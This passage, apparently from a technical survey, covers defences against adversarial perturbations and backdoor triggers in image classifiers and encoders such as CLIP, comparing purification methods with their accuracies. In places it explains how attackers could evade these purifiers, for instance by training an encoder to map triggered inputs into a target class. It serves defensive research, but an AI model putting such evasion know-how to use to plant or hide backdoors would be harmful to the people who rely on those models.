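| 0.40 | 77.41% | 75.80% |

At 0.05, the attack still causes a 26-point drop. At 0.40, the drop is less than two points, but the purifier itself now causes most of the errors.

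Yoon and colleagues argue that the noise drowns out the perturbation and makes the picture resemble the noisy ones on which the score network trained. The noise only partly hides the perturbation, however. The attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8/255, or 0.031, and noise of 0.25 is eight times as large. But a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, and if the attacker changes all of them by the full amount, the perturbation has a total length of 1.74, while the noise along that direction is still only 0.25. Anyone who knew the pattern could easily find it in the noisy picture. The denoiser must still remove the perturbation, which it can do because clean pictures rarely contain such a pattern.

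Noise helps even less against large changes. On a set of common corruptions such as blur, fog and pixelation, average accuracy was 80.49% when the purifier added no noise and 77.45% with noise of 0.25. The classifier alone reached 71.89%. A sticker on a stop sign is presumably also too large for noise of this size to cover.

### Noise that is neither too small nor too large

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used a diffusion model, the kind of many-level denoiser behind many image generators. Their method, DiffPure, starts not from pure noise, as a generator does, but from the suspicious picture $x_a$ with some noise mixed in:

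$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\varepsilon .$$

As the time $t^*$ increases from 0 to 1, $\alpha(t^*)$ falls from 1 to nearly 0. The diffusion model then returns to time 0 in many small steps. Each step follows the score for the current noise level and adds a little fresh noise.

Nie and colleagues proved one result for each side of their argument. Noise must not be too small because it is what brings attacked and clean pictures together. They showed that a standard measure of the difference between the two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, keeps falling as the noise grows, until the two are identical. Noise must not be too large because it also carries the purified picture $\hat x$ away from the clean original $x$. With high probability,

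$$\|\hat x-x\|\le\|\varepsilon_a\|+\sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1}\;C_\delta+\gamma(t^*)\,C_s .$$

Here $\varepsilon_a$ is the perturbation, $\gamma(t^*)$ grows with the amount of noise, and $C_\delta$ and $C_s$ are constants. At $t^*=0$ the image is unchanged, so the last two terms vanish and the error is just the perturbation. The bound is lowest there, so by itself it gives no reason to purify. Justifying an intermediate $t^*$ requires both results, and neither gives a specific value. Nie and colleagues found the best values by trial, between 0.075 and 0.15 on CIFAR-10 depending on the type of informed attack.

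Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that a small distance also doesn't guarantee the right class. They picture data in two clusters, at −1 and 1, where a noisy point from one cluster can end up in the other. If the clusters are very narrow and equal in size, a point that starts at 1 ends up in the wrong cluster about 3% of the time at noise level 0.5, 22% at level 1 and 40% at level 2.

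*Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows the same pattern for DiffPure on ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell from 73.96% at $t^*=0.2$ to 72.85% at 0.3 and 61.71% at 0.4, while poisoned accuracy against an informed attacker peaked at 48.24% at $t^*=0.3$.

Using the same diffusion model, Nie and colleagues compared their random reverse steps with a deterministic version and with Langevin dynamics. The choice had little effect on clean pictures, with accuracy between 87% and 91% for all three, but the random reverse steps did far better against informed attackers. Nie and colleagues describe their method as too slow for real-time use because its running time grows with $t^*$.

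### Uneven and amplified noise

DiffPure uses one noise level for every picture and every pixel, but several later methods vary it. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) sets the level for each picture from the length of its score, so a picture that looks far from clean data gets more noise. Yoon and colleagues had already tried a cruder version, which used a score threshold to decide which pictures received the noise treatment meant for attacked ones. This raised their clean accuracy from 86.14% to 95.74%, so most of the damage to clean pictures came from unnecessary noise. Because both methods rely on the score, they can miss corrupted inputs at the bottom of an energy valley, where the score is close to zero.

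Pei and colleagues vary the noise within a picture, adding heavy noise to the regions the classifier responds to most strongly and light noise elsewhere. The diffusion model first reconstructs the heavily noised regions, using the rest of the picture as context, and then removes the light noise everywhere. On ImageNet they used $t^*=0.4$ for the important regions and 0.2 for the rest. Clean accuracy was 74.51%, about the same as DiffPure's with 0.2 throughout, and poisoned accuracy against an informed attacker was about 19 points higher. One weakness is that the map of important regions comes from the classifier the attacker is trying to mislead. If that classifier had a backdoor, the trigger might not show up on the map.

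Nguyen and colleagues add much more noise than DiffPure, then pull the image toward a target during denoising. The target is a random offset from the input, with a length between a set minimum and maximum. The pull weakens as the noise falls and stops before the end. The maximum keeps the result recognisable, and the minimum is meant to stop the purifier from rebuilding the perturbation. Their proof shows that the result stays within the maximum with high probability. It gives much weaker support for the minimum, because for a run of 30 steps its lower bound on the chance of exceeding even a tiny minimum is below 1%.

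Their system takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet picture, against 4.13 seconds for DiffPure on the same hardware. It is faster mainly because it uses a newer diffusion model that needs only 29 steps; the amplified noise has little to do with it. They also report record accuracy against informed attackers on ImageNet. The steering suits small perturbations. Its target is the suspicious picture plus a small offset, so any sticker in the picture is also in the target.

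### Cleaning the training pictures instead

The same descent can stop a backdoor from forming. *PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defends against an attacker who slips subtly altered pictures into a training set. The defender runs every training picture through a purifier once, then trains the classifier as usual. One version takes 150 Langevin steps on a learned energy, and another adds noise and removes it over 75 diffusion steps.

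Bhat and colleagues chose these numbers by measuring distances. As a poisoned picture moves, it gets farther from where it started and, at first, closer to the clean original. After about 150 Langevin steps or 75 diffusion steps, it first becomes closer to the original than to the poisoned version. Further steps mostly remove detail. This is the most concrete way of choosing a stopping time in any of these papers, but it requires pairs of clean and poisoned pictures, so a defender has to calibrate it on known attacks.

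They tested it on Narcissus, an attack that hides a faint trigger in correctly labelled pictures. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned, the results were as follows:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.95% | 94.89% |
| JPEG compression | 1.78% | 92.94% |
| PureGen, energy | 1.39% | 92.92% |
| PureGen, diffusion | 1.64% | 90.99% |

Ordinary JPEG compression did about as well as the learned energy here. PureGen did better than JPEG on CINIC-10, a larger and more varied set of small photographs, where attack success was 18.89% with JPEG, 7.73% with the energy and 4.76% with diffusion.

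PureGen's energy did not need clean training data. When Bhat and colleagues trained it on pictures that all carried the Narcissus poison, the attack still succeeded only 1.55% of the time. A stronger version of the attack, with pixel changes twice as large and 10% of the training set poisoned, succeeded 77.50% of the time against the energy and 69.38% against diffusion.

Here 150 steps are enough, whereas Hill and colleagues needed more than 1,000. The counts are not directly comparable because the papers use different step sizes. Removing a training-set trigger is also plausibly easier than removing an adversarial perturbation. The trigger must survive in many pictures consistently enough for the network to learn it, whereas an adversarial perturbation works on one picture, and whatever is left of it may still change the label.

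Purifying CIFAR-10 a single time took about 15 minutes with the energy and 70 with diffusion, while training one classifier took about an hour. Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025), some of whom had worked on PureGen, considered this too slow for large training sets, so *PUREVQ-GAN* drops the descent. Its network encodes a picture as an 8×8 grid of vectors, replaces each vector with the nearest of 512 stored ones, and decodes the result. Each grid position holds 9 bits, so the encoded picture has only 576 bits, compared with 24,576 in the original. The stored vectors usually don't represent a faint trigger, so the replacement removes it. A second network, trained to tell real pictures from decoded ones, keeps the output sharp. Without it, the pictures were blurry and clean accuracy fell.

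One pass through this bottleneck is more than 50 times as fast as the iterative methods. Against Narcissus, attack success was 1.64% and clean accuracy was 94.61%, almost as high as an undefended classifier's. The comparison with PureGen is not quite even, because Branch and colleagues trained their network on the same data set that it then purified. In their main tests, Bhat and colleagues trained PureGen on separate data, which probably lowered its clean accuracy somewhat.

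In the bottleneck, which has no stopping time, the number of stored vectors controls a similar trade-off. With 64 vectors, the attack success rate was already near zero, and increasing the number to 512 brought back detail.

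## Why purify the latent representation instead of the image?

A purifier that works on pixels has to rebuild the whole picture, although the classifier uses only a small part of what the picture contains. An ImageNet picture at the usual input size has about 150,000 pixel values, and a common version of CLIP turns them into a latent of 768 numbers. Purifying the latent should therefore take much less computation, and a repaired picture is unnecessary if only the label matters. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) argues that purifying the latent should also work better, and describes its method as the first purifier for the latents of a model trained on images and text together.

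### A lower bound on purification risk

Zhang and colleagues treat an attack as a random process that moves a clean sample $x_{\text{ben}}$ to an attacked one $x_{\text{adv}}$, and purification as the same process in reverse. They define purification risk $\mathcal R$ as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the purifier's path and the attack's path. A risk of zero means that the purifier exactly retraces the attack, in the statistical sense. The intermediate steps can only add to the divergence, so comparing just the two ends of each path gives a lower bound:

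$$\mathcal R\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\sigma^2\Delta t\;\mathbb E\big[\|\nabla\log p(x_{\text{adv}})\|^2\big]\;-\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,p_{\text{ben}}\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise level of the process and $\Delta t$ its short duration. The first term comes from the KL divergence between two Gaussians, one for the attack step and one for the purification step. Both have variance $\sigma^2\Delta t$, and their centres lie $\sigma^2\Delta t\,\|\nabla\log p\|$ apart. For Gaussians of equal variance, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance.

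This term is large where the log-density is steep, and it tends to grow with the number of dimensions. For a Gaussian with unit variance, the average squared length of the score equals the number of dimensions, so it would be about 150,000 for the image and 768 for the latent. Real images are not Gaussian, but the example shows why the term might be smaller in latent space.

The second term lowers the bound when attacked samples look very different from clean ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a space where attacked samples are easy to detect is also good for purifying them.

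### Comparing the divergence in three kinds of space

To find such a space, they attacked CLIP on 512 ImageNet pictures with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. They then estimated how likely the clean and attacked versions were under several models. The likelihoods of the two groups barely differed under a diffusion model of pixels. They differed more under a model of image-only latents from the image generator Stable Diffusion. In CLIP's image-text space, the divergence between the two groups was several orders of magnitude larger than in pixel space and clearly larger than in the image-only space.

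Part of this gap follows from how the attack works. AutoAttack can change each pixel only slightly and is designed to push CLIP's latent into another class within that limit, so a successful attack should shift the latents much more than the pixels. The comparison does not show that the divergence would stay large if the attacker also tried to keep the latent's energy low.

The bound itself is weak support for latent purification, because a lower bound does not limit how high the risk can be. If the risk is at least 2 in pixel space and at least 1 in latent space, the actual risk could still be 3 in pixel space and 10 in latent space. The risk also measures how closely one random process reverses another, and a purifier could do this imperfectly and still restore every label.

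The second term also appears to have the wrong sign. To derive it, Zhang and colleagues split a logarithm of the form $\log\frac{ab}{cd}$ into $\log\frac bd$ minus $\log\frac ac$, but the two parts should be added. Their derivation sets the right-hand side equal to a KL divergence, which can never be negative, yet with the printed minus sign that side becomes negative once attacked and clean samples differ enough. With a plus sign, a large divergence would count against CLIP's latent space, and only the smoothness term would favour it.

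### Two ways to score a CLIP latent

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on 400 million captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption vectors that point in similar directions. It can then classify a picture without further training by comparing the picture's latent vector with the vectors for captions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a truck". It picks the class with the highest cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

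The length of a vector has no effect on this angle, so CLIPure changes only the direction. It splits the latent into a length $r$ and a unit vector $u$, and repeats the update

$$u\leftarrow u+\eta\,\frac{\partial\log p(z)}{\partial u},\qquad z\leftarrow r\,u$$

for ten steps with $\eta=30$, normalising $u$ again before each step. When Zhang and colleagues updated the latent without normalising it, they struggled to get more than 10% accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures, whatever settings they tried.

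The two variants differ in how they estimate $\log p(z)$. CLIPure-Diff uses a diffusion model from the image generator DALL·E 2 that produces CLIP image latents from text. It adds noise $\varepsilon$ to the latent, and the network predicts that noise from the noisy latent $z_t$ and the vector $\bar t$ for a text with no class name, "a photo of a." The squared error of the prediction serves as the energy:

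$$\log p(z)\approx-\|\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\bar t)-\varepsilon\|^2 .$$

CLIPure-Cos needs no generative model. It treats $\log p(z)$ as proportional to $\cos(z,\bar t)$, the similarity between the latent and the same blank text. In practice, $\bar t$ is an average over 80 phrasings.

Both CLIPure variants are much faster than DiffPure on CIFAR-10. CLIPure-Cos does very little computation, so it takes 0.00041 seconds per picture, 1.14 times as long as CLIP alone. CLIPure-Diff takes 0.01 seconds, about 28 times as long as CLIP, and DiffPure takes 2.22 seconds, more than 6,000 times as long.

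Its energy has a single valley, at the blank text, and that valley is the same for every picture. If $u$ and $\bar t$ both have length one, the gradient of their cosine similarity is $\bar t-\cos(u,\bar t)\,u$. Each step therefore produces a weighted sum of the latent and the text vector, and so do ten steps. After ten steps the latent points in the direction of

$$u+\kappa\,\bar t,$$

where $\kappa$ depends only on the angle between the original latent and the text. In effect, the method adds the same vector to every latent and varies only the amount. This raises or lowers the score of each class according to how similar its name is to the blank text, but it cannot single out the perturbation in a particular picture. The fixed shift in *Kill it with FIRE* is similar, except that its direction comes from the attack the defender wants to undo.

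The step size of 30 is also far too large for a smooth descent. If a latent starts 78° from the blank-text vector, the first step moves it past that vector to about 10° on the other side, and the second brings it back to 69°. After ten steps it is 58° away on its original side, as if the method had added 0.41 times the blank-text vector. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues use this back-and-forth motion to explain why clean accuracy stays so high.

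### CLIPure's reported accuracy

Zhang and colleagues tested both variants with AutoAttack. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no defence | 95.2% | 0.0% | 74.9% | 0.0% |
| DiffPure | 90.1% | 71.3% | 71.2% | 44.4% |
| CLIPure-Diff | 95.2% | 88.0% | 73.1% | 65.0% |
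| CLIPure-Cos | 95.6% | 91.1% | 76.3% | 72.6% |

The reported gain is from 71.7% to 91.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.6% to 72.6% on ImageNet. The 71.7% is the result of the best earlier purifier, but another kind of defence in the same comparison reached 75.7%. The 59.6% comes from classifiers that did not use purification.

CLIPure's reported accuracies under attack are all unreliable. Zhang and colleagues have since disclosed that a coding oversight hid the purifier's gradients from the attack, and each variant's accuracy fell below 4% in at least one corrected test. The clean accuracies and running times are unaffected, so the CLIPure results now support only the claims that latent purification is fast and need not reduce accuracy on clean images.

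Another result from the same experiments suggests that purifying in a latent space is not enough by itself. Zhang and colleagues also purified the image-only latents of Stable Diffusion, which can serve as a classifier. Purification reduced its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.8% to 37.9%, and its accuracy under attack was 6.9%. They caution that the comparison with CLIP is indirect because Stable Diffusion is a generator with different training data.

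### Searching a generator's input space

"Latent" can also refer to the random vector from which an image generator produces a picture. *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) purifies a picture by searching for such vectors. Its method, CMAP, uses a consistency model, which is related to a diffusion model but turns noise into a picture in one step, and always produces the same picture from the same noise.

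Let $G(w)$ be the picture that the generator makes from noise vector $w$. CMAP starts with ten random vectors and adjusts them by gradient descent until their pictures resemble the suspicious picture $x_a$. The loss is

$$\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\Big[\|G(w_i)-x_a\|_1-\alpha\,\mathrm{SSIM}\big(G(w_i),x_a\big)\Big]+\beta\Big[\|m-m_0\|^2+\|s-s_0\|^2\Big].$$

The first bracket measures the fit to the suspicious picture, using pixel error and the structural similarity index (SSIM). The second compares the mean $m$ and spread $s$ of the ten vectors with the mean $m_0$ and spread $s_0$ of the noise that the generator normally receives. After 200 steps on CIFAR-10, or 300 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the classifier labels all ten generated pictures, and the most common label becomes the final prediction. Running the generator on ten vectors for 200 steps means 2,000 runs for one small CIFAR-10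 picture.

The idea is that a generator trained on clean pictures can easily produce a horse but not an adversarial perturbation. However, a consistency model's noise vector has as many numbers as the picture, so the generator can reproduce the perturbation too, and the team found that it does with too many steps. The $\beta$ term limits this but also reduces detail. At $\beta=0.0001$, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.53% on clean images and 65.07% under a strong gradient attack. At 0.0005, it was 88.73% and 74.60%, and at 0.002 both fell, to 80.67% and 71.20%. CMAP thus has the same trade-off as a purifier that follows an energy for a limited number of steps.

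With the middle setting, CMAP reached 78.67% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.84% for the best other purifier tested. On the ImageNet subset it reached 39.87% under the gradient attack, about six points above the next best, but its clean accuracy was only 61.93%, compared with 78.62% for the classifier alone. The attacks took their gradients from a stand-in diffusion process instead of CMAP's own search. The team acknowledges that these attacks may not fully exploit the method, so the reported accuracy under attack is probably too high.

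Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of generator. With a generative adversarial network (GAN), clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 45.80%, because gradient descent often failed to find a vector that reproduced the picture. With a variational autoencoder, which compresses a picture and reconstructs it, clean accuracy was 92.80%. On the ImageNet subset, the autoencoder was more accurate than the consistency model both on clean pictures (68.20% versus 61.93%) and under the gradient attack (43.60% versus 39.87%). When the attack limited the perturbation's total length instead of the change to each pixel, the consistency model was slightly more accurate.

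None of these tests involved a backdoor. CMAP's loss favors reproducing everything in the picture, so a generator that can produce a yellow square would probably reproduce the sticker on the stop sign.

### Removing a trigger from the picture

Some backdoor defences try to remove the sticker by damaging the whole picture and then restoring it. *BDFirewall* (2025) describes one of them, ZIP, which turns the picture grey and blurs it by averaging neighbouring pixels. This is meant to destroy the trigger, and a pretrained diffusion model then restores the lost content. DataElixir also uses a diffusion model, but it first tries to identify the poisoned pictures and purifies only those.

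*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate description of the image's content. Before the image is blurred, a trusted tagging model produces tags and more detailed numerical features from it. Both then guide Stable Diffusion as it restores the blurred image. In one example, a trigger makes the classifier label a church as a dog, but the tags still include "church", "tower" and "spire", and none relates to dogs.

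Yu and colleagues compared the three methods against five backdoor attacks. The table gives averages for GTSRB, a set of traffic signs in 43 classes, and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They measured the time on Imagenette images.

| Method | Data | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Poisoned accuracy | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GTSRB | 98.08% | 99.77% | 5.90% | – |
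| ZIP | GTSRB | 81.30% | 6.77% | 75.29% | – |
| DataElixir | GTSRB | 94.83% | 13.62% | 34.34% | – |
| SemPurify | GTSRB | 90.81% | 2.35% | 85.76% | – |
| None | Imagenette | 86.15% | 89.92% | 18.82% | – |
| ZIP | Imagenette | 81.25% | 6.61% | 78.79% | 1.04 |
| DataElixir | Imagenette | 86.25% | 34.37% | 55.73% | 15.29 |
| SemPurify | Imagenette | 83.71% | 3.18% | 82.57% | 0.51 |

ZIP lowers clean accuracy by about 17 points on traffic signs, where blurring can easily erase the details that distinguish one sign from another. DataElixir loses little clean accuracy because it leaves most clean pictures alone. But it restores the right label for only about a third of the triggered signs, even though few of them still receive the attacker's label. SemPurify has the highest poisoned accuracy on both datasets, and much of this seems to come from the tagging model. On Imagenette, with a faint cartoon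 elephant as the trigger, poisoned accuracy was 72.58% with the detailed features alone and 77.65% with the tags added.

Results for the same defence differ widely between papers. For ZIP on CIFAR-10 with a small patch as the trigger, Yu and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.90%, whereas *Lite-BD* (2026) reports 100%. Patch size may explain part of the difference. Yu and colleagues used a 2×2-pixel patch. In *Beyond Small Patches*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) found that attack success against ZIP rose from 5.56% with a 3×3 patch to 39.12% with a 7×7 patch. A blur that removes four pixels can leave a larger patch recognisable, and the diffusion model may then restore the patch with the rest of the image. SemPurify also relies on blurring, and Yu and colleagues tested it on small pictures with only the 2×2 patch, so its figures may not carry over to larger triggers.

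Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's method, TRIM, repaints parts of the picture instead of blurring all of it. It divides the picture into regions, paints over one at a time, and checks whether the label changes. It then repaints only the regions that changed the label, excluding large ones that probably show the main object. In their tests on CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced average attack success to 3.77% with 85.83% clean accuracy, compared with 35.23% and 80.19% for ZIP. Attack success stayed higher, at 16.34%, for triggers that vary from picture to picture. TRIM is also slow on large pictures, because each repainting with Stable Diffusion takes nearly six seconds.

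Image-space methods also depend on a generator that does not treat the trigger as part of a normal image. *DataElixir* (2023) reports that its own defence failed against the BadNets trigger when its diffusion model was trained on pictures that carried that trigger, though it still worked against others. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), Xiang, Zhao and colleagues created an invisible trigger inside Stable Diffusion's latent space. Purification with DataElixir only reduced their attack's success rate from 98.27%, 72.44% and 97.56% on three datasets to 78.28%, 51.20% and 81.50%.

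However, purifying the image has one clear advantage against backdoors. A photograph of a stop sign with a sticker on it still shows a stop sign, so a good enough restorer can recover the sign, whereas the backdoored encoder's latent may contain no information about it.

### When the energy is already low

Even without a backdoor, descending an energy restores the right label only under certain conditions. Suppose latents are single numbers, with stop signs clustered around −3 and speed-limit signs around 3, each with a spread of 1. The energy then has two valleys, separated by a ridge at 0. Suppose also that an imperfect classifier puts its boundary at −1.5.

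If an attack moves a stop sign's latent from −3 to −1, the classifier's label changes, but descent returns the latent to −3 and restores the correct label. If the attack moves the latent to 1, descent takes it to 3 and the label stays wrong. Purification can correct an error only when the latent has crossed the classifier's boundary but not the energy ridge.

A backdoor can place the latent at 3, where the energy's slope is almost zero, so the purifier leaves it there. A better energy would not help, since this one already describes the clean data perfectly. Adding noise would help only if it were strong enough to carry latents over the ridge, but it would then carry the latents of clean speed-limit signs over too.

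The same limit applies to every method that uses only the latent. If stickered stop signs and clean speed-limit signs have the same distribution of latents, any such method must treat them alike. If it labels 60% of the stickered stop signs "stop", it will also label 60% of the clean speed-limit signs "stop". Poisoned accuracy on the first group and clean accuracy on the second therefore cannot add up to more than 100%.

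Adversarial perturbations do not usually reach this extreme. In CLIPure's plot of the latents of 30 CIFAR-10 images, the attacked ones lay in a different region from the clean ones, a difference that an energy can use. The attacker there had to use an encoder that someone else had trained. An attacker who trains the encoder can add a loss term that pulls triggered latents into the target cluster.

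Some backdoors leave the features of poisoned samples distinguishable from those of clean ones. Xiang and colleagues list several defences that rely on this difference to search for poisoned training samples. An energy learned from clean latents might also catch these attacks. If the attacker has removed the difference, the defender needs information about the image that did not pass through the suspect encoder.

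## How can a trigger be removed when the corrupted latent already looks normal?

If a backdoored encoder gives the stickered stop sign an ordinary speed-limit latent, the defender needs another source of information about what the picture shows. The Platonic Representation Defense (Chen et al., June 2026) runs the same picture through two public encoders that the attacker did not tamper with. Those encoders should still place the stickered sign among the stop signs, because they were not trained to treat the sticker as a trigger. The defence flags the suspect latent if it does not fit the public encoders' latents, and repairs it by moving it to a value that does.

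### Why independent encoders tend to agree

The latents of two encoders cannot be compared number by number. They may differ in length, and even if they don't, the tenth number in one has nothing to do with the tenth number in the other. Researchers instead compare which pictures each encoder treats as similar. For an encoder $f$, the kernel

$$K(i,j)=\langle f(x_i),f(x_j)\rangle$$

is the inner product of the latents of pictures $i$ and $j$, and two encoders are aligned if their kernels are similar. One measure of alignment lists each picture's ten nearest neighbours under each encoder and counts the overlap. If three pictures appear on both lists, the score is 0.3.

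Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used such a score to compare 78 vision models with different designs, training tasks and data. Models that did well on a broad set of vision tasks were more aligned with each other than weak models were. The team conjectured that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the world behind the data, and named it after Plato's ideal reality. One of their arguments is that every additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for models that can do many tasks.

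Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison of eight models on ImageNet, including models trained on images alone, models trained on images with captions, generative encoders, and a language model with vision. All showed substantial alignment. Untrained copies of the same networks scored below 0.01, so the alignment comes from training, not from the networks' design.

Later papers dispute how far this convergence goes. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that after statistical calibration, agreement about near neighbours still grew with model size, but agreement about the overall arrangement did not. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration itself can remove such a trend, so they consider global convergence an open question.

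The defence can work without settling this dispute. It only requires a clean picture's latent to be reasonably predictable from other encoders' latents for the same picture. A trained network makes this prediction, so the encoders don't need to arrange pictures in the same way.

### An energy that depends on the references

The encoder under suspicion is the source encoder, and the trusted ones are reference encoders. Write $s$ for the source latent and $r=(r_1,\dots,r_K)$ for the latents of $K$ reference encoders. The conditional energy $E(s,r)$ defines how probable a source latent is, given what the references output for the same picture:

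$$p(s\mid r)\propto\exp(-E(s,r)).$$

The energy is low when source and references fit together. During purification the references stay fixed, and only $s$ moves.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, stop signs had latents around −3 and speed-limit signs around 3, and a backdoor had put the stickered stop sign at 3, where the plain energy has no slope. If the references make it certain that the picture is a stop sign, the conditional energy is $\tfrac12(s+3)^2$, whose only valley is at −3. At 3 its value is 18 and its slope is 6, so a detector would flag the latent, and thirty steps of size 0.1 would bring it to about −2.75.

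Real references are less certain. If a picture with these reference latents is a stop sign only 90% of the time, the energy has a second minimum at 3, only 2.2 units higher than the one at −3. A detector can still measure that difference, but plain descent starting at 3 stays there.

Adding enough noise solves the problem. At noise level 1, the best denoiser returns 2.99 for the corrupted stop sign at 3. At noise level 5, it returns −1.7, which is on the stop-sign side. At that same level, it returns 2.7 for a clean speed-limit sign at 3 whose references favour "speed limit" by the same 90%. Without references, it would return 1.1 for both pictures, because both are at 3.

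### One network design, trained for two tasks

Chen and colleagues use the same design for a detector and a purifier. For each encoder, a small network converts that encoder's latent to a vector of 1,536 numbers, called a token. With two references, there are three tokens, one for the source and one for each reference. A 12-layer transformer, the kind of network used in language models, lets the source token draw information from the reference tokens. Training uses only clean pictures, without class labels.

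The detector learns to tell matched sets of latents from shuffled ones. In a matched set, all the latents come from one picture. In a shuffled set, the source latent, some of the references or all of the latents come from other pictures. The detector computes

$$-E(s,r)=\alpha\cdot\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(h_s,h_k)+\beta,$$

where $h_s$ and $h_k$ are the source and reference tokens after the transformer, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers. Training uses the noise-contrastive loss described earlier, with four shuffled sets for every matched one.

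With $M$ shuffled sets per matched one, an ideal detector would learn

$$-E(s,r)=\log\frac{p(s\mid r)}{M\,p(s)}.$$

Dividing by $p(s)$ removes the effect of how common the source latent is, so the detector responds to disagreement rather than to how unusual the picture is. A plain energy would be high for a picture that is merely unusual.

The purifier is a denoiser. Its loss is the usual denoising loss, except that the network also receives the references, without added noise:

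$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\Big[\lambda(\sigma)\,\big\|D_\theta(s+\sigma\varepsilon,\,r,\,\sigma)-s\big\|^2\Big].$$

The weight $\lambda(\sigma)$ balances the noise levels. By Tweedie's identity, the denoiser's correction now gives the slope of the conditional log-density, $\log p_\sigma(s\mid r)$. As the noise grows, the source latent becomes less informative, so the network has to rely more on the references.

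In 10% of the training examples, all references are set to zero, so the denoiser also learns to work without them. This lets a defender adjust how strongly the references steer the result. The default setting uses only the denoiser's output with references.

In tests of the design, the transformer did better than two simpler ways of mixing the tokens. Making it wider helped more than making it deeper. Widening a 12-layer version from 512 to 1,536 raised the cosine similarity between repaired and original latents from about 0.74 to 0.77, while going from 8 to 16 layers changed the similarity by less than 0.002.

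### The stickered stop sign at test time

Once trained, the system handles the stickered sign as follows:

1. The picture goes through the suspect encoder and both references. The suspect encoder returns a speed-limit latent, and the references return latents typical of a stop sign with something stuck to it.
2. The detector compares the three latents. The source token points in a different direction from the reference tokens, so the energy is high and the picture can be flagged.
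3. The purifier rescales the source latent using statistics from clean data and moves it through a series of decreasing noise levels. At each level it uses the denoiser's output, which depends on the references.
4. The classifier that was built for the suspect encoder receives the repaired latent and labels the picture.

The movement in step 3 follows the equation

$$\frac{ds}{d\sigma}=\frac{s-D_\theta(s,r,\sigma)}{\sigma}.$$

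As $\sigma$ decreases, $s$ moves toward the denoiser's output. The default method, Heun's, takes a trial step, recomputes the direction at the new point, and then steps from the original point along the average of the two directions.

The paper gives no value for the largest noise level. With a moderate value, the method corrects the source latent, but with a very large one, it discards the source latent and predicts a new one from the references.

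In either case, the repaired latent has the format that existing classifiers and search tools use. A defender who instead replaced the suspect encoder with a trusted one would have to rebuild everything that depends on the old encoder. For a single small classifier, however, rebuilding might be easier than running three encoders and a purifier.

### What the two propositions guarantee

Chen and colleagues prove two results, both about detection. The first concerns an ideal energy, $E^\star(s,r)=-\log p(s\mid r)$, to which any function of $r$ alone may be added. Let $S$ and $R$ be the source and reference latents of a random clean picture. For matched latents, the average ideal energy is the conditional entropy $H(S\mid R)$, the uncertainty about the source latent that remains once the references are known. For latents from two independently drawn pictures, it is the full entropy $H(S)$ plus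 a penalty for using the wrong conditional distribution. The difference is

$$\text{gap}=I(S;R)+\mathbb E_R\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_S\,\|\,P_{S\mid R})\big]\;\ge\;I(S;R),$$

where $I(S;R)=H(S)-H(S\mid R)$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much the references reveal about the source latent.

Suppose each latent records only "stop" or "speed limit", both are equally common, and source and reference agree on 90% of pictures. The average energy is then 0.33 for matched latents and 1.20 for mismatched ones. The gap is about 0.88, of which 0.37 is mutual information.

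Chen and colleagues describe positive mutual information as the empirical content of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. This condition is much weaker than convergence, since two encoders that shared only a sensitivity to brightness would meet it. It is more useful to ask how large the gap is for a given pair of encoders.

The second proposition turns an average gap into a limit on errors. Let $\gamma$ be the gap for a learned energy, and let $\kappa$ describe how widely the energies scatter around their averages. If the scatter has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, then

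$$\mathrm{AUC}\ge1-2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\gamma^2}{8\kappa^2}\Big),$$

where AUC is the detection score that is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. The paper notes that the condition holds automatically for an energy with a limited range, with $\kappa$ equal to half the range. But the gap can't be larger than the range, so $\gamma$ is at most $2\kappa$ and the formula gives at most −0.21. Since an AUC is never negative, this version guarantees nothing. A tighter version in the appendix reaches 0.63 at best. A strong guarantee therefore requires evidence that the energies scatter much less than their range allows.

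A larger limitation is that the mismatched latents in both propositions come from two randomly chosen clean pictures, whereas a backdoor sends all triggered latents to one target class. Those latents may lie where no clean latent does, and a picture's true class may closely resemble the target.

The learned energy also differs from the ideal one by a term that depends only on the source latent. This term cancels when training shuffles clean latents, because shuffling does not change how often each latent occurs, but it need not cancel for triggered latents. Neither proposition covers whether purification restores the right class, so evidence for that has to come from experiments.

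### Recovery from nine backdoor attacks

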